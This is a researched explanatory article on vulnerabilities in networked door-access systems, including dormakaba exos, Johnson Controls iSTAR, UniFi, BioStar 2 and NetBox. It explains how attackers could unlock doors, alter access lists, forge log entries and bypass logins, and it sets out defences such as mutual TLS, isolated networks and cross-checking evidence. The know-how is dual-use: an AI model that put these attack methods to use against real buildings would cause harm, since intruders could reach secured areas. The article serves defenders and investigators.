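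When a browser opens a bank's website, the bank's server presents a certificate. This is a digital document, signed by a certificate authority, that links a particular public key to a particular name. The browser checks the authority's signature and compares the name on the certificate with the one in the address bar. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key. If any of these checks fails, the browser can warn the user, who can leave.

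In *I'm the One Who Doesn't Knock* (2018), a post on his blog System Overlord, Tomaschik points out that a door device may have no name to check, or only one that exists inside the company. It also has no ordinary screen to show a warning. If it fails, its replacement needs its own identity before it can communicate securely. In his slides, he adds that these devices have slow processors and little storage, and that their network should not reach the internet.

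Tomaschik considered three ways of using TLS and found a weakness in each. One was for the manufacturer to install a certificate in every device, and for each device to accept any other that had one. Customers would have almost nothing to set up, but an attacker could get a valid certificate by buying a device or stealing the key from one. Another was for each customer to run a private certificate authority, so that devices would reject any certificate it hadn't issued. This would require loading a key and certificate into every device, which Tomaschik doubted was feasible at scale.

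In his most automated design, each device has a hardware key and uses it to request a certificate from the customer's system when it first connects. The network must be trustworthy at that moment, because an intruder already on it might interfere with the enrollment. This seems the least serious of the weaknesses, because the risk lasts for the hours of an installation rather than the life of the product.

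Tomaschik put only part of the blame on manufacturers. He wrote that security professionals had not given device developers the tools to establish trust between machines in real buildings.

### A test system from an old office

Researchers can rarely buy a large organization's door system, and used parts often won't run without licensed server software. SEC Consult happened to have one, dormakaba's exos, which it chose for a new office in Vienna in 2017. After the company moved out in 2023, Stockenreitner and Schober took the equipment apart and rebuilt it as a test system with the management server, electronic locks and a biometric terminal. They wanted to learn whether flaws in the system would let someone into areas it was supposed to protect.

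The tests covered two generations of controller, which dormakaba calls access managers. The older K5 runs Windows CE, an operating system for small devices, and the newer K7 runs Linux. Changing the operating system removed fewer old problems than one might expect, because dormakaba had carried over almost all of the K5's software components, including a web server that a hobbyist had published as a demonstration.

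The study produced more than 20 findings. dormakaba's *Security Advisories* page divides them among three notices, all dated 26 January 2026, on the management software, the controllers and a card reader with a PIN pad. Stockenreitner and Schober also list what each attack requires. Ten of the 20 entries require only a connection to the right network, and three require physical access to a device. dormakaba told the researchers that several thousand customers were affected, a small proportion of them in high-security environments.

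The test system was one customer's installation from one manufacturer, so the study cannot show how common these flaws are elsewhere. But it was a working product with genuine licenses, and the researchers could compare it with installations they had seen in security assessments for clients.

### The interface that took orders from anyone

The central finding, CVE-2025-59097, concerns the interface the management server uses to control the K5 and K7. The researchers selected "Release door once" in the management software and recorded the network traffic. The software sent the command as readable text, without a login. When the researchers sent the same message from another computer, the relay clicked again.

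The message was not encrypted, carried no proof of who sent it, and had no protection against replay. An intruder would not need to record a message first. They would need only network access and the controller's identifier, which follows a documented numbering scheme and is easy to guess.

The interface also accepted configuration changes. Stockenreitner and Schober report in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Access Manager* that an attacker could open every connected door permanently or for a set period, remove a requirement that tied a door to the alarm system, and change the administrator's password. These changes are more useful to an intruder than unlocking a door once. An altered alarm requirement could also go unnoticed until someone compared the controller's settings with the intended ones.

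NVD's *CVE-2025-59097 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists SEC Consult's severity score of 9.3. It classifies the problem as both missing authentication and an insecure default setting. The second label is important because owners could already protect the controllers. They could configure IPsec, which protects traffic between machines at the network level, on the K5 and turn on mutual TLS on the K7. Both were off by default, so two buildings with identical controllers could have had very different security, depending on what the installer did.

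Experience with passwords suggests that installers often skip such steps. Stockenreitner and Schober write that in the many dormakaba installations they encountered during client assessments, every controller's web page still accepted the factory password. All were older models, which never force anyone to change it. This informal sample covers only clients who had asked for a security assessment, but it makes it seem unlikely that most owners had configured IPsec.

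Several other flaws in the controllers also involved weak proof of identity or poorly protected secrets:

- After someone logged in to the web page, the controller treated every request from the same network address as logged in. Many computers can share one address, for example behind a company's remote-access service, so one administrator's login could admit all of them.
- A debugging service sent card numbers and PIN pad keystrokes to anyone who connected. It was off by default, but an outsider could turn it on with the controller's identifier, and the researchers saw live installations where it was already sending its most detailed output.
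- The K7 was supposed to replace its factory root password with a random one. It did so only if its clock showed 2022 or later, so a controller whose clock had never been set could keep the factory password.
- The web server allowed outsiders to download the controller's database, including stored PINs. dormakaba had already fixed this before SEC Consult contacted it, but one of the test devices had never received the update.

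The researchers also suspected a command injection flaw in the function that changes the K7's password. They could not run a command through it, and an attacker would need to log in first.

According to Security Affairs' *Dormakaba flaws allow to access major organizations’ doors*, dormakaba said an attacker must already have access to the customer's internal network or hardware. The researchers' list supports this for the most serious flaws. But this is a weak defense of the interface, because a person with access to an office network shouldn't be able to open every door in the building.

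### What mutual TLS proves

dormakaba first proposed adding TLS to the interface, and the researchers objected that this would not help. In ordinary TLS, the machine that accepts a connection proves its identity, but the machine that opens the connection need not. An intruder could connect to the controller, receive proof that it was a genuine controller, and then send the unlock command through an encrypted channel.

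Mutual TLS closes this gap by requiring certificates from both machines. Stockenreitner and Schober later tested a system that used it and confirmed that their original attack no longer worked, because a laptop without a certificate could not send commands to the controller.

They also found that the controller checked only whether an authority on its trusted list had signed the certificate, and did not check the name in it. Each controller had its own valid certificate for communicating with the server, so any controller could send commands to any other.

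This is the difference between authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who or what the sender is, while authorization determines what that sender may do. An employee badge proves that its holder works for a company, but a guard should not open the vault for everyone who has one. In the system that the researchers tested, the rule was roughly:

accept the command if the certificate is valid

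A safer rule would be:

accept the command if the certificate is valid *and* it belongs to the management server

In a building with 40 controllers, each controller should accept commands only from the server, which makes 40 permitted routes from a sender to a controller. If each controller also accepts commands from the other 39, there are 40 × 40 = 1,600 routes. Unless the network blocks some of them, an intruder who takes over the least protected controller can then open doors throughout the building.

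Mutual TLS offers little more protection than the original interface if the controllers trust the wrong certificate authority. Many companies already run an authority that issues certificates to all their office computers. If the installer configures the controllers to trust that authority, they will accept a certificate from any of those computers, and an intruder who compromises a receptionist's PC could send door commands.

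SEC Consult recommends a separate certificate authority for the door system. That would exclude office computers, but a compromised controller would still hold a valid certificate. To remove that risk, controllers have to check the sender's identity or role, or the network has to block traffic between controllers. dormakaba told the researchers that it might improve certificate checking in a future release.

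The study also found that K7 controllers with firmware older than version 06.00 do not encrypt their storage chip, so anyone who removes the chip can read the certificates and keys on it. Someone who took a controller near a lobby might then be able to use its certificate to send commands to a controller guarding a more sensitive room. Tomaschik had worried about this kind of key theft in 2018.

Even strict checks on a command's sender do not stop an intruder who controls the management server. The intruder's commands come from the right machine with the right certificate, so the controllers accept them.

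### The iSTAR flaws of 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, nearly seven years after Tomaschik's report to Software House, another unauthenticated link in the company's products became public. Installers set up iSTAR controllers with the iSTAR Configuration Utility. CISA's *Johnson Controls Software House iStar Door Controller (Update A)* (2024) reports that on the affected controllers, communication with this program does not support authentication. An attacker needs no login. CISA rates the possible harm to the controller's integrity and availability as high, and the severity score is 9.1.

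The flaw affects every version of the iSTAR Pro, Edge and eX, and Johnson Controls advises owners to replace them. Owners of the Ultra and Ultra LT can install firmware 6.6.B or later. CISA added these five models to its list of affected products in July 2025, more than a year after it first published the advisory.

Reid Wightman of Dragos, an industrial equipment security company, reported that flaw and six others, which appear in CISA's *Johnson Controls iSTAR Ultra, iSTAR Ultra SE, iSTAR Ultra G2* (2025). Three more command injection flaws followed in December 2025. CISA's *Johnson Controls iSTAR* (2025) covers two of them, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-43873* (2025) describes the third. The table shows what an attacker needs to exploit each flaw.

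| CVE | What the flaw allows | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-32752 | Use of the configuration link without authentication | Network access only |
| CVE-2025-53695 | Command injection that gives root access | A login |
| CVE-2025-53696 | Malicious code in parts of the firmware that the startup check skips | A login, through CVE-2025-53695 |
| CVE-2025-53697 | Use of a default root password | Command access, for example through CVE-2025-53695 |
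| CVE-2025-53700 | Theft of a key that signs software for other products | A login, through CVE-2025-53695 |
| CVE-2025-53698 | Access to a hidden maintenance console | Physical access |
| CVE-2025-53699 | Typing commands on a keyboard plugged into a USB port | Physical access |
| CVE-2025-43873, 43875 and 43876 | Command injection that gives access to the device | A login |

Only the 2024 flaw resembles the Google and dormakaba cases, in which a stranger on the network could send instructions directly. The others require a login or physical access, which is an improvement. But how much a login requirement helps depends on the passwords, and a low-level account is enough to exploit the command injection flaws that CISA scored at 8.8 each.

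The incomplete firmware check is also a failure to authenticate software. The iSTAR Ultra and Ultra SE verify at startup that their firmware is genuine, but versions up to 6.9.2 left some portions unchecked. According to Johnson Controls' *Product Security Advisory* (2025), an attacker could reach those portions through the command injection flaw. Malicious code stored there could presumably survive a restart.

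CISA identifies the stolen key as the software signing key for Tyco's network video recorders, so it could cause harm outside the door system. An attacker who had the key might be able to make altered recorder software appear genuine, but would still need a way to install it. A flaw in a door controller could therefore weaken the camera evidence that might expose misuse of the controller.

For the flaws that require physical access, Johnson Controls tells owners to keep controllers in a locked enclosure with a switch that detects tampering. It also recommends turning off the controller's web server after installation, which should block the August command injection flaw because the flaw is in the web application.

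Firmware 6.9.3, which Johnson Controls released in 2024, fixed that flaw on all the affected models. On the newer G2 models, it also fixed the two flaws that CISA described in December. The Ultra and Ultra SE needed version 6.9.7.CU01 to fix those two, so a logged-in attacker could still run commands on either model if its owner had updated only to 6.9.3 after reading the August notice.

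## Changing who may enter and what the log says

An intruder who controls the management server can edit the access list as well as unlock doors. A forced unlock usually lasts a few seconds, while an edited permission lasts until somebody notices it when reviewing the list, though this difference depends on what the intruder edits.

### Three edits to an access list

In the earlier example, a technician may enter the server room on weekdays between 08:00 and 18:00. Suppose an intruder can write to the server's database.

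The intruder could create a badge record with an invented name and the number of a card they already hold. Comparing the badge list with the payroll should reveal the invented name, but in a building with hundreds of contractors, many legitimate cardholders will not be on the payroll either.

If the intruder changes the technicians' timetable to allow entry at any time, a reviewer who checks the list of people will see no new names. One timetable often covers a whole group, so a single edit might extend the hours of fifty people. The intruder still needs a card that opens the door during the day, so this edit is most useful to an insider or a thief with a stolen badge.

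Restoring a former employee's badge may be the hardest edit to notice by eye, because the name, photograph and history are real and a guard may even remember the face. The intruder needs the old card or a working copy. A reviewer looking for unfamiliar names would probably miss the change, but comparing active badges with employees' leaving dates would reveal it.

Unlocking a door differs from granting a permission more reliably in whether the system's own checks approve the person than in how long the access lasts. An intruder who edits an entrance's unlocking schedule, or who has root on a controller, can keep a door unlocked for hours or days. However, a guard can notice that a door is unlocked at 03:00, whereas a person using a valid card would not stand out.

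How long an intruder's edit to the permissions list lasts depends on how often the owner reviews the list. If a company reviews it once a year and the edit happens at a random point in the year, the edit will last six months on average. With quarterly reviews, the average falls to about six and a half weeks. Both figures assume that the reviewer checks the list against a record the intruder could not change.

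### Accounts built into dormakaba's server

SEC Consult tested the management server of dormakaba's exos system as well as the controllers. In *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Kaba exos 9300*, Stockenreitner and Schober describe seven flaws in the server software.

One of them, CVE-2025-59091, is in the service behind the guards' map of the building. The service collects status reports from the controllers so the map can show open doors and active alarms. A guard can also use the map to release a door, and the service passes the command on.

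This service required a username and password, but dormakaba had built the same accounts into every customer's copy, and the passwords were readable in the program files. Anyone with a copy of the software could therefore log in to another customer's server. NVD's *CVE-2025-59091 Detail* lists a severity score of 9.3 from SEC Consult, which rated the attack as requiring no privileges. That seems right, because a password shared by every customer does little to show who is logging in.

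The researchers wrote a program that logged in with one of these accounts and asked the service to release a door, and the door opened. The program needed only the built-in password, the door's identifier and a network connection to the server. dormakaba's code labels the accounts "legacy", but Stockenreitner and Schober saw exos still using them and sending their passwords over the network unencrypted. Their article mentions five accounts, while their advisory and NVD give the number as four.

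Mutual TLS would not have stopped this attack, because the command reaches the controller from the genuine server. Version 4.4.1 of exos blocks the attack by default, but owners of older versions have to make the change manually.

### PINs and log entries without a login

The exos server also had an interface for exchanging data with other equipment, and this one required no login (CVE-2025-59090). The researchers did not have time to test it fully, but they found two serious ways to misuse it.

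An outsider could send a card number and a controller's identifier, and the server would return the card's permissions and its PIN in plain text. The card numbers the researchers saw were short and sequential, so an outsider could count upward and collect the PIN of every enrolled card.

A PIN is supposed to make a lost or stolen card useless. The exos database stored PINs under home-made encryption that used the same key in every installation, and the researchers wrote a script that reversed it. An intruder who has the PINs only needs to steal a card to open a door that requires both, and the list of permissions shows whose card is worth stealing.

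The same interface accepted reports of events at doors. Stockenreitner and Schober sent a made-up report, choosing the door, badge number, date and method of entry (card, PIN or biometric reader). The server wrote the event to its "Access logbook" without checking that it had happened, and accepted both past and future dates.

A forged log entry is much more dangerous to an innocent person when the intruder can choose which access method it records. If a false entry shows that an employee used a card to enter the server room at 02:10, investigators might wonder whether someone had borrowed the card. If it shows a fingerprint instead, it seems to prove that the employee was there, even though nobody touched a reader.

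The researchers do not report deleting genuine events through this interface, so an intruder with no other access could add false log entries around a genuine one but might be unable to erase it.

A third service accepted door status reports without a login (CVE-2025-59092). The researchers used it to make the operator's screen show a door as released and open when they had not opened it. The screen stayed wrong until the next update arrived. An intruder might use such reports to send guards to the wrong door, or to produce so many false warnings that the guards ignore a real one.

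dormakaba later told the researchers that this service could open doors too. Its purpose was to let people open doors from Symbian phones, a feature that dates back more than 20 years. The company said that customers very rarely have the license for it and that it would remove the feature.

### Writing to the exos database

Stockenreitner and Schober do not report changing a permission through any of these three services. To do that, an intruder would want the database, which holds the users, badges, permissions and PINs.

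exos logs in to its database with a password that the software generates during installation. It calculates the password from fixed text, the server's name and a random value stored on the server. Any ordinary user of that server can read the value, so anyone who knows the method can repeat the calculation. The researchers did this and logged in. The account they reached can read most of the tables and can add or change rows in many of them.

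They do not describe adding a badge, and "many" tables may not include every one an intruder would need. Still, CVE-2025-59093 comes closest of the exos findings to the three edits described above. Unlike the others, it requires access to the server itself, not just to its network.

Another flaw is that the exos management program lets a user schedule any other program to run at a set time, and the server runs it with the highest Windows permissions. The researchers confirmed this with a harmless test program. Someone who has an account in the door software but no administrative rights on the server could therefore take over the server. An administrator's ordinary edits to entry permissions may leave a record of who made them, but someone with full control of the server might be able to change both the entry permissions and the record.

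The researchers list every version of exos as affected by the database and scheduling flaws unless the owner makes changes by hand. An owner who installed 4.4.1 but made no manual changes would have fixed the built-in accounts but could still have both flaws.

### UniFi Access in 2025

Ubiquiti sells network equipment, cameras and door hardware under the UniFi name, and one console can manage all of them. An application called UniFi Access controls the doors.

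MITRE's *CVE-2025-52665* (2025) describes a management interface that UniFi Access exposed without proper authentication. An attacker needed access to the management network but not an account. Ubiquiti introduced the flaw in version 3.3.22 and fixed it in 4.0.21, so installations still running earlier versions did not have it. An installation's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it was vulnerable.

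According to ITdaily's *Critical Bug in UniFi Access Allows Hackers to Open Doors*, researchers at Catchify Security found the fault in an interface that starts backups. The fault let an outsider run code without logging in, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. Catchify reported it on 9 October 2025. Ubiquiti assessed the report the same day and paid a $25,000 reward.

ITdaily writes that attackers could unlock doors, read data from NFC credentials (cards and phones that communicate at very short range) and create new credentials. Creating a credential would add a new badge record, as in the first example, but without the administrator's password. The article does not describe Catchify opening a door or enrolling a card. All three consequences are plausible because the vulnerable application manages doors and credentials.

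ITdaily also advises administrators to audit their NFC credentials after updating. The update closes the interface but cannot identify a badge an intruder has already added.

### One web address with two meanings

On 21 May 2026, Ubiquiti disclosed five flaws in UniFi OS, the platform that runs UniFi Access and the other applications. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Ubiquiti UniFi OS* (2026) covers the three most severe, all of which scored 10 and can be exploited by an attacker who has not logged in. The affected products include Ubiquiti's routers, gateways and video recorders, as well as UniFi OS Server, a version that customers install on their own computers.

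The security firm Bishop Fox worked out how the three flaws combine by comparing the vulnerable version of UniFi OS Server, 5.0.6, with the corrected version, 5.0.8. *Popping Root on UniFi OS Server* (Williams, 2026) explains the result.

Every request to the console carries an address identifying the service it is for. A front-end program receives the request and queries a login gateway to determine whether the sender must prove their identity. Some addresses must be exempt because users need to reach them before they have logged in. The gateway recognized exempt requests by the first part of the address, exactly as the sender had written it.

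The front program then decoded any encoded characters in the address, resolved any steps that meant "go back up one level", and used the result to choose a service. An attacker could write an address that began in the exempt area but led somewhere else once decoded and resolved. The gateway approved the request based on the beginning of the address, and the router delivered it to an internal service that was designed to receive only requests that had already passed the login check.

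A visitor could get past a careless reception desk in the same way. The visitor hands over written directions that say "Go to the visitors' lounge, come back out, and turn left into the records room." The receptionist lets in anyone whose directions start with the lounge. A porter then follows the directions to the end and leaves the visitor in the records room, where the staff assume that reception has checked everyone.

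Once past the gateway, the attacker could reach an update service that inserted a software package's name into a system command without checking it. This allowed command injection, as the VertX flaw had ten years earlier. The injected command ran under a service account with limited permissions, but that account could run several administrative tools as root without a password, including one that installs software. The attacker could therefore install a package whose setup script ran as root.

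Ubiquiti had two CVE numbers for the injection. CVE-2026-33000, which scores 9.1, covers an attacker with a login, and CVE-2026-34910, which scores 10, covers one who uses the gateway flaw to do it without a login. An owner who saw only the first might have concluded that strong passwords would keep attackers out.

In version 5.0.8, the console rejects a request if the two readings of its service name differ. The update service accepts only approved package names and no longer sends them through the shell. Ubiquiti also removed the service account's access to two of the administrative tools, but Williams found that another account still had a permission that could lead to root access.

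### What Bishop Fox tested

Williams carried out the whole attack on a live copy of version 5.0.6. To test the injection without causing damage, Bishop Fox sent a command that made the server wait for a fixed time. The vulnerable version took that much longer to reply, while 5.0.8 rejected the request at once. The researchers then installed their own package, which read a file that only root can open. They also copied a secret key from the server and used it to log in as the console's owner.

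These tests covered UniFi OS Server only. For Ubiquiti's hardware consoles, Williams relies on the company's statement that the same flaws affect them.

When the researchers logged in as the owner, the console returned a profile with permission to unlock doors and fully control cameras. Williams infers that an attacker with this access could open doors, change schedules and lockdowns, enroll or clone cards and faces, switch off cameras, and delete footage. The article does not describe a door opening or a newly enrolled card working.

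The inference is strong for most of that list, because an owner is supposed to be able to unlock doors, change schedules and enroll people. Cloning an existing card is less certain, because it depends on the card type and on whether the console stores the card's secret or only its number.

According to Williams, an attacker with root access can read card data and facial-recognition templates. Unlike cards, employees' faces cannot be replaced after a theft. Attackers have also used access to UniFi equipment to add accounts. OffSeq's *GHOSTWORKER* describes a gateway on which investigators found two unauthorized administrator accounts.

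### Why forged sessions survived the update

After an administrator logs in, the console issues a session token, a short piece of data that names the user and carries a signature. The browser sends the token with each later request, so the administrator does not have to keep typing a password. In simplified form, the signature is:

signature = MAC(key, "user: owner, revision: 7")

UniFi OS signs tokens with the same kind of function that can protect an unlock command between a server and a controller. It uses one secret key to make and check the signatures, so anyone who copies the key can write a valid token for any user. The console's only other check is the user's revision number, which an intruder with root can read from the same disk as the key.

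Version 5.0.8 fixed the flaw that let an intruder steal the key, but it did not change the key, so tokens forged with a stolen key still worked after the update. Williams confirmed this by presenting a forged owner token to both versions, and both accepted it. Restarting the console or resetting the owner's password would not have helped either, because neither changes the key.

Replacing the key invalidates the forged tokens, but it does not undo what an intruder did with them. Williams warns that a forged owner session can set a new root password, which remains valid after the key changes. A badge enrolled through a forged session would presumably also keep working after the owner updated the software and replaced the key.

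Researchers have continued to find flaws in the same products. Ubiquiti issued two notices on 26 August 2026. *Security Advisory Bulletin 068* (2026) concerns a network switch, and number 067 lists 22 flaws, mostly in UniFi software. Four of these are in UniFi Access, and each has a score of 9.9 and requires an account with low privileges. Bulletin 067 also lists two ways to bypass the UniFi OS login, one with a score of 10. A July bulletin listed another bypass, also through a path traversal.

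Ubiquiti does not say whether an attacker could combine a login bypass with the flaws in UniFi Access. The May attack shows why an owner should not rely on the login requirement until both updates are installed. The long lists of flaws may also mean that more people are looking for them. Ubiquiti credits one researcher, Brandon Rossi, with finding all four Access flaws.

### BioStar 2 and the editing of user records

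The UniFi and exos researchers worked on their own test systems. In August 2019, Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found real customers' records on the open internet. The records came from BioStar 2, an access control platform from the South Korean company Suprema that identifies people by their faces and fingerprints.

vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019), the original report, says that the team reached the database with a web browser. It contained 27.8 million records, including fingerprint data, security clearances, records of entry to secure areas, and administrators' passwords in plain text. The team found it on 5 August, and the company closed it on 13 August.

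According to vpnMentor's report, a criminal with an administrator's password could create a user with their own face and fingerprints, replace an existing user's fingerprints with their own, and alter the activity logs. The report describes these as possibilities and does not document the team changing any records. Rotem made a stronger claim to The Guardian, quoted by IBTimes UK: "We [were] able to change data and add new users."

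Together, the two reports are good evidence that an outsider could have edited the records. The researchers had the passwords, and an administrator's account normally allows such edits. The reports do not show that an edited record reached a door reader and opened a door, and nobody describes trying this.

Replacing an employee's fingerprint would be harder to notice than any of the three edits described earlier, because the record would still belong to a current employee with the correct permissions and unchanged hours. A reviewer could compare the access list with the staff list and find no difference. The most likely warning would come from the employee, because the fingerprint reader would start rejecting them. An intruder who could add a second fingerprint and leave the original in place would avoid this.

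Suprema says in BBC News' *Biostar 2* that the number of people affected was "significantly less" than reports had suggested. Rotem said his team had limited itself to hundreds of samples for ethical reasons and had converted about half a dozen into visible fingerprints. From the samples, the team estimated that the database held more than a million fingerprints. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London who was not involved, thought sampling was reasonable.

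vpnMentor's suggestion that all 1.5 million BioStar 2 installations could be vulnerable was almost certainly too broad. Biometric Update quotes Suprema's president as saying that the incident affected a limited number of customers who used the product's cloud interface. vpnMentor had also mentioned AEOS, an access control system from the Dutch company Nedap. Nedap replied that AEOS connected only to copies of BioStar 2 on customers' own servers and had no link to the cloud version. None of this affects what an outsider could have done to the customers whose records were exposed.

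NVD's *CVE-2026-9509 Detail* describes a 2026 flaw in BioStar 2 that lets an outsider take the server offline without logging in. The server stays offline until someone restarts it. The outage doesn't change anyone's permissions, but it may delay the cancellation of a stolen badge.

### NetBox and Verkada

LenelS2's NetBox combines access control and event monitoring, so an intruder who breaks into it may be able to reach both the permissions and the log. CISA's *LenelS2 NetBox* covers versions up to 5.6.1 and scores the product's hard-coded password 9.8, or critical. Honeywell rates the same flaw "High" and gives its "Critical" rating to a command injection flaw that lets an attacker run commands with elevated permissions. CISA says that attack requires no authentication.

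Neither notice reports anyone editing a badge or a log entry. The comparison with exos is still fairly close, because both products had a built-in password that gave a stranger the same access as a legitimate user.

In a cloud-managed system, the supplier runs the management server for many customers at once. The supplier can fix every customer's server in a day, but one stolen credential at the supplier may expose many buildings. This trade-off applied to BioStar 2's cloud service, and the March 2021 breach of Verkada, which sells cloud-managed cameras and door controllers, also illustrates it. Intruders gained administrator-level access and watched customers' video. The case is mainly evidence about cameras and does not show that anyone altered door permissions.

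### What a door log can prove

Even without tampering, a log entry such as "Badge 3051, Access Granted, 14:10" shows only that a controller approved a card. Someone other than the cardholder may have been carrying it, and whoever used it may have walked away without opening the door.

Once an intruder controls the server, a log entry may show only that somebody wrote a line in a database. How much an investigator can recover then depends on which other machines hold a copy of the log and when they received it.

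One way to detect forged events is to compare the exos server's log with the controller's own memory. An event that an intruder sends directly to the server never happened at a door, so it should be missing from the controller. This comparison works only if the intruder did not also control the controller and the controller has not yet discarded its older events. On Trellix's Mercury panel, where the attack program ran on the controller, the server received no event to compare.

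Copies of the log on a separate machine also help reveal later changes, but they cannot show that an entry was true when the server first recorded it. Williams points out that an intruder with root on a UniFi console can clear its local logs but cannot erase records the owner has already sent elsewhere. If an intruder adds an entry on Monday and dates it the previous Thursday, a copy made on Friday will not contain it. But if the intruder gives a false entry the current time, the server will send it to the copy along with the true ones.

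To test that, an investigator needs evidence that did not pass through the door system. Suppose a server-room door has a second sensor wired to a separate alarm recorder, and a corridor camera sends its footage to a machine that the door server cannot reach. After a break-in, the investigator compares the door log, the alarm record and the footage for one night.

| Time | Door log | Separate sensor | Camera | Likely explanation |
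|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:12 | Badge 3051 granted | Door opened and closed | The badge's owner enters | An ordinary entry |
| 02:10 | Badge 3077 granted by fingerprint | No opening | Empty corridor | An invented entry |
| 02:41 | No entry | Door opened and closed | A stranger enters | A forced unlock or a deleted entry |
| 03:15 | Badge 3102 granted | Door opened and closed | A stranger enters | A stolen badge or an altered access list |

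The sensor alone would not establish what happened at 02:10, because an employee might have used the reader and then changed their mind. The camera footage rules that out because it shows an empty corridor. The footage is also needed at 02:41, because a person leaving by the inside handle could open the door without a badge.

The entry for 03:15 is the most troubling because the log is accurate. The system approved badge 3102, and the sensor recorded the door opening. If the camera had missed the stranger's face, all three records would have been consistent with a normal visit. Comparing a log with other evidence can expose false events, but it may not reveal a false permission, because the events that follow really happen. To find a false permission, the investigator has to establish who gave badge 3102 its access and check this against a staff list or an approval that the intruder could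 not edit.

The clocks also have to agree. If the door server runs 90 seconds slow, a genuine entry may seem to have no matching opening. The investigator can measure the difference by matching ordinary daytime entries to their openings before examining the night's records.

Camera footage is not independent evidence of an entry if the same account controls both the camera and the door. On a UniFi console that manages both, the owner's account can unlock the door and delete the footage of it. A door sensor's records are not independent either if the sensor reports only to the compromised controller.

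## What "remote" means inside a building

CISA describes the Mercury flaws as "Exploitable remotely". If a controller is on the public internet, the attacker could be anywhere in the world. More often, the attacker must first get onto a network inside the building. How hard that is depends on the site, and in some buildings only a few guards and technicians could exploit the flaws.

### Four starting positions

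An attacker might reach a controller from four positions.

| Position | Who is already there | What an outsider must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | Anyone | Find the device's address |
| Office network | Employees, and anyone who controls one of their computers | Take over a computer or find a working network socket |
| Dedicated security network | Guards, door-system administrators and the integrator | Take over one of their machines or reach a cable |
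| Cable or device at the door | Anyone who can stand there | Handle the equipment without being noticed |

Attackers can move between these positions. Someone abroad who takes over an employee's laptop through a malicious email is effectively on the office network.

CVSS also has four categories for where an attack comes from, but they do not match these positions. In *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, calls them Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical. Network covers any attack that could cross a router, with possible attackers "up to and including the entire Internet". Adjacent applies when the technology itself confines the attack to a local network or a similarly limited group, as Bluetooth does. Local covers attacks through a keyboard or a login session, for example, and Physical requires the attacker to touch the device.

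The category reflects how far an attack could travel if nothing blocked it. FIRST tells analysts to leave a site's own firewall rules out of the base score, so a controller behind three firewalls gets the same rating as one on the open internet. For example, NVD's entry for the 2025 flaw in UniFi Access describes the attacker as someone with access to the management network, yet the flaw is rated Network and scores 10.0.

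Owners can adjust the score for their own site. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), written for version 3.1, lets an analyst change Network to Adjacent when the device is on a secure network that cannot be reached from the internet. In the guide's example, this lowers a database flaw's score from 6.4 to 5.4. The same change would lower the worst Mercury flaw's score only from 10.0 to 9.7 because the possible harm is so great, even though only people who can get onto that network, rather than anyone on the internet, could attack the device.

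### The case for isolation

Manufacturers reasonably reply that a controller needs to communicate only with the management server and perhaps a few other machines. If the owner puts the door equipment on its own network, with no route from the internet or the office, outsiders cannot send it messages. They therefore cannot exploit a flaw that requires sending one, whatever its severity score.

dormakaba relied on this argument in heise's *Access control systems* when SEC Consult published its findings, and Carrier's objection to Trellix's scores was similar.

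Unlike patching, isolation also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. CISA recommends isolating the Mercury panels, and so did Povolny, who helped find their flaws, in The Daily Swig's *Manufacturer addresses threat to integrity and availability of products sold*. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) gives the same advice in its *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024), but only "wherever possible", and accepts that some sites may need a shared network.

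Remote maintenance can expose an isolated network. CISA advises owners who need remote access to use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the site, but warns that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. If an integrator's laptop is infected, an attacker could use its VPN connection to reach a network the owner considers isolated.

It is hard to tell how many owners isolate their door systems. Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security products, reports in *2025 Report Exposes Widespread Device Security Risks* (2025) that 77.74% of networks are poorly segmented, but its definition doesn't fit this question well. The company counts a local network as poorly segmented when neither ordinary computers nor smart devices make up more than 55% of the machines on it. A network with 90 laptops and 10 door controllers would therefore not count as poorly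 segmented, although any of those laptops might be able to send commands to the doors.

The isolation argument also depends on strangers being unable to touch the network's cables. That is a reasonable assumption for most office equipment, but some door equipment has to be installed where strangers can reach it.

### What SEC Consult saw at customers' sites

Stockenreitner and Schober describe several ways to reach a door network from outside the secured area. They draw on assessments of clients' buildings and on their own test system.

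Their most surprising example is the fingerprint reader that companies often add beside the card reader, so that a stolen card is not enough to open the door. The fingerprint reader has to be on the unsecured side, and many models connect by Ethernet to the internal network, where they communicate with the controllers and the management server. A stranger may then only have to undo a few accessible screws to remove the reader and connect to that network through its cable. The researchers concluded that in multiple cases the second factor had made the system less secure.

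A simpler card reader does not create the same opening. One dormakaba model is little more than an antenna that passes the card's data to the controller over a coaxial cable. An intruder who removes it can connect to one controller's card input, but not to the network. Owners therefore need to know how each reader is wired, which they cannot tell by looking at its front.

The intruder at the fingerprint reader has to touch equipment, but the flaws they can then exploit over its cable are still rated Network. Other flaws require physical access to the vulnerable device itself. dormakaba's combined card reader and PIN pad comes off the wall without tools, and older versions reveal each key press through contacts on the back. Stockenreitner and Schober fitted a small computer behind one that sent the PINs over Wi-Fi. This flaw scores only 5.1, and an intruder would still need a card, but the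 attack works even if the door network is isolated.

Controllers can also be in the wrong place. dormakaba requires installers to put them inside the secured area, and NPSA's guide says the same of controllers, their power supplies and any network equipment. The researchers found some outside it at clients' sites, and also found controllers under the benches of a check-in area at a very large European airport. Someone who opens such a controller may not need a software flaw, because they can switch the relays by hand.

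Stockenreitner and Schober made these observations during security work and chance encounters, not through a survey, and they do not give the number of sites. They say the problem with networked readers affects almost all manufacturers.

*The Riskiest Connected Devices in 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Forescout, offers some independent support. It analyzes data on millions of devices from the first week of February 2026. It describes time clocks and RFID readers as equipment that integrators install and security teams then overlook, and warns that they can be inconspicuous entry points in places open to guests, such as hospitals and shops. It also found that access control systems often had exposed management services, but it does not give the share of buildings where a visitor could reach one.

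### From the guest area to the server room

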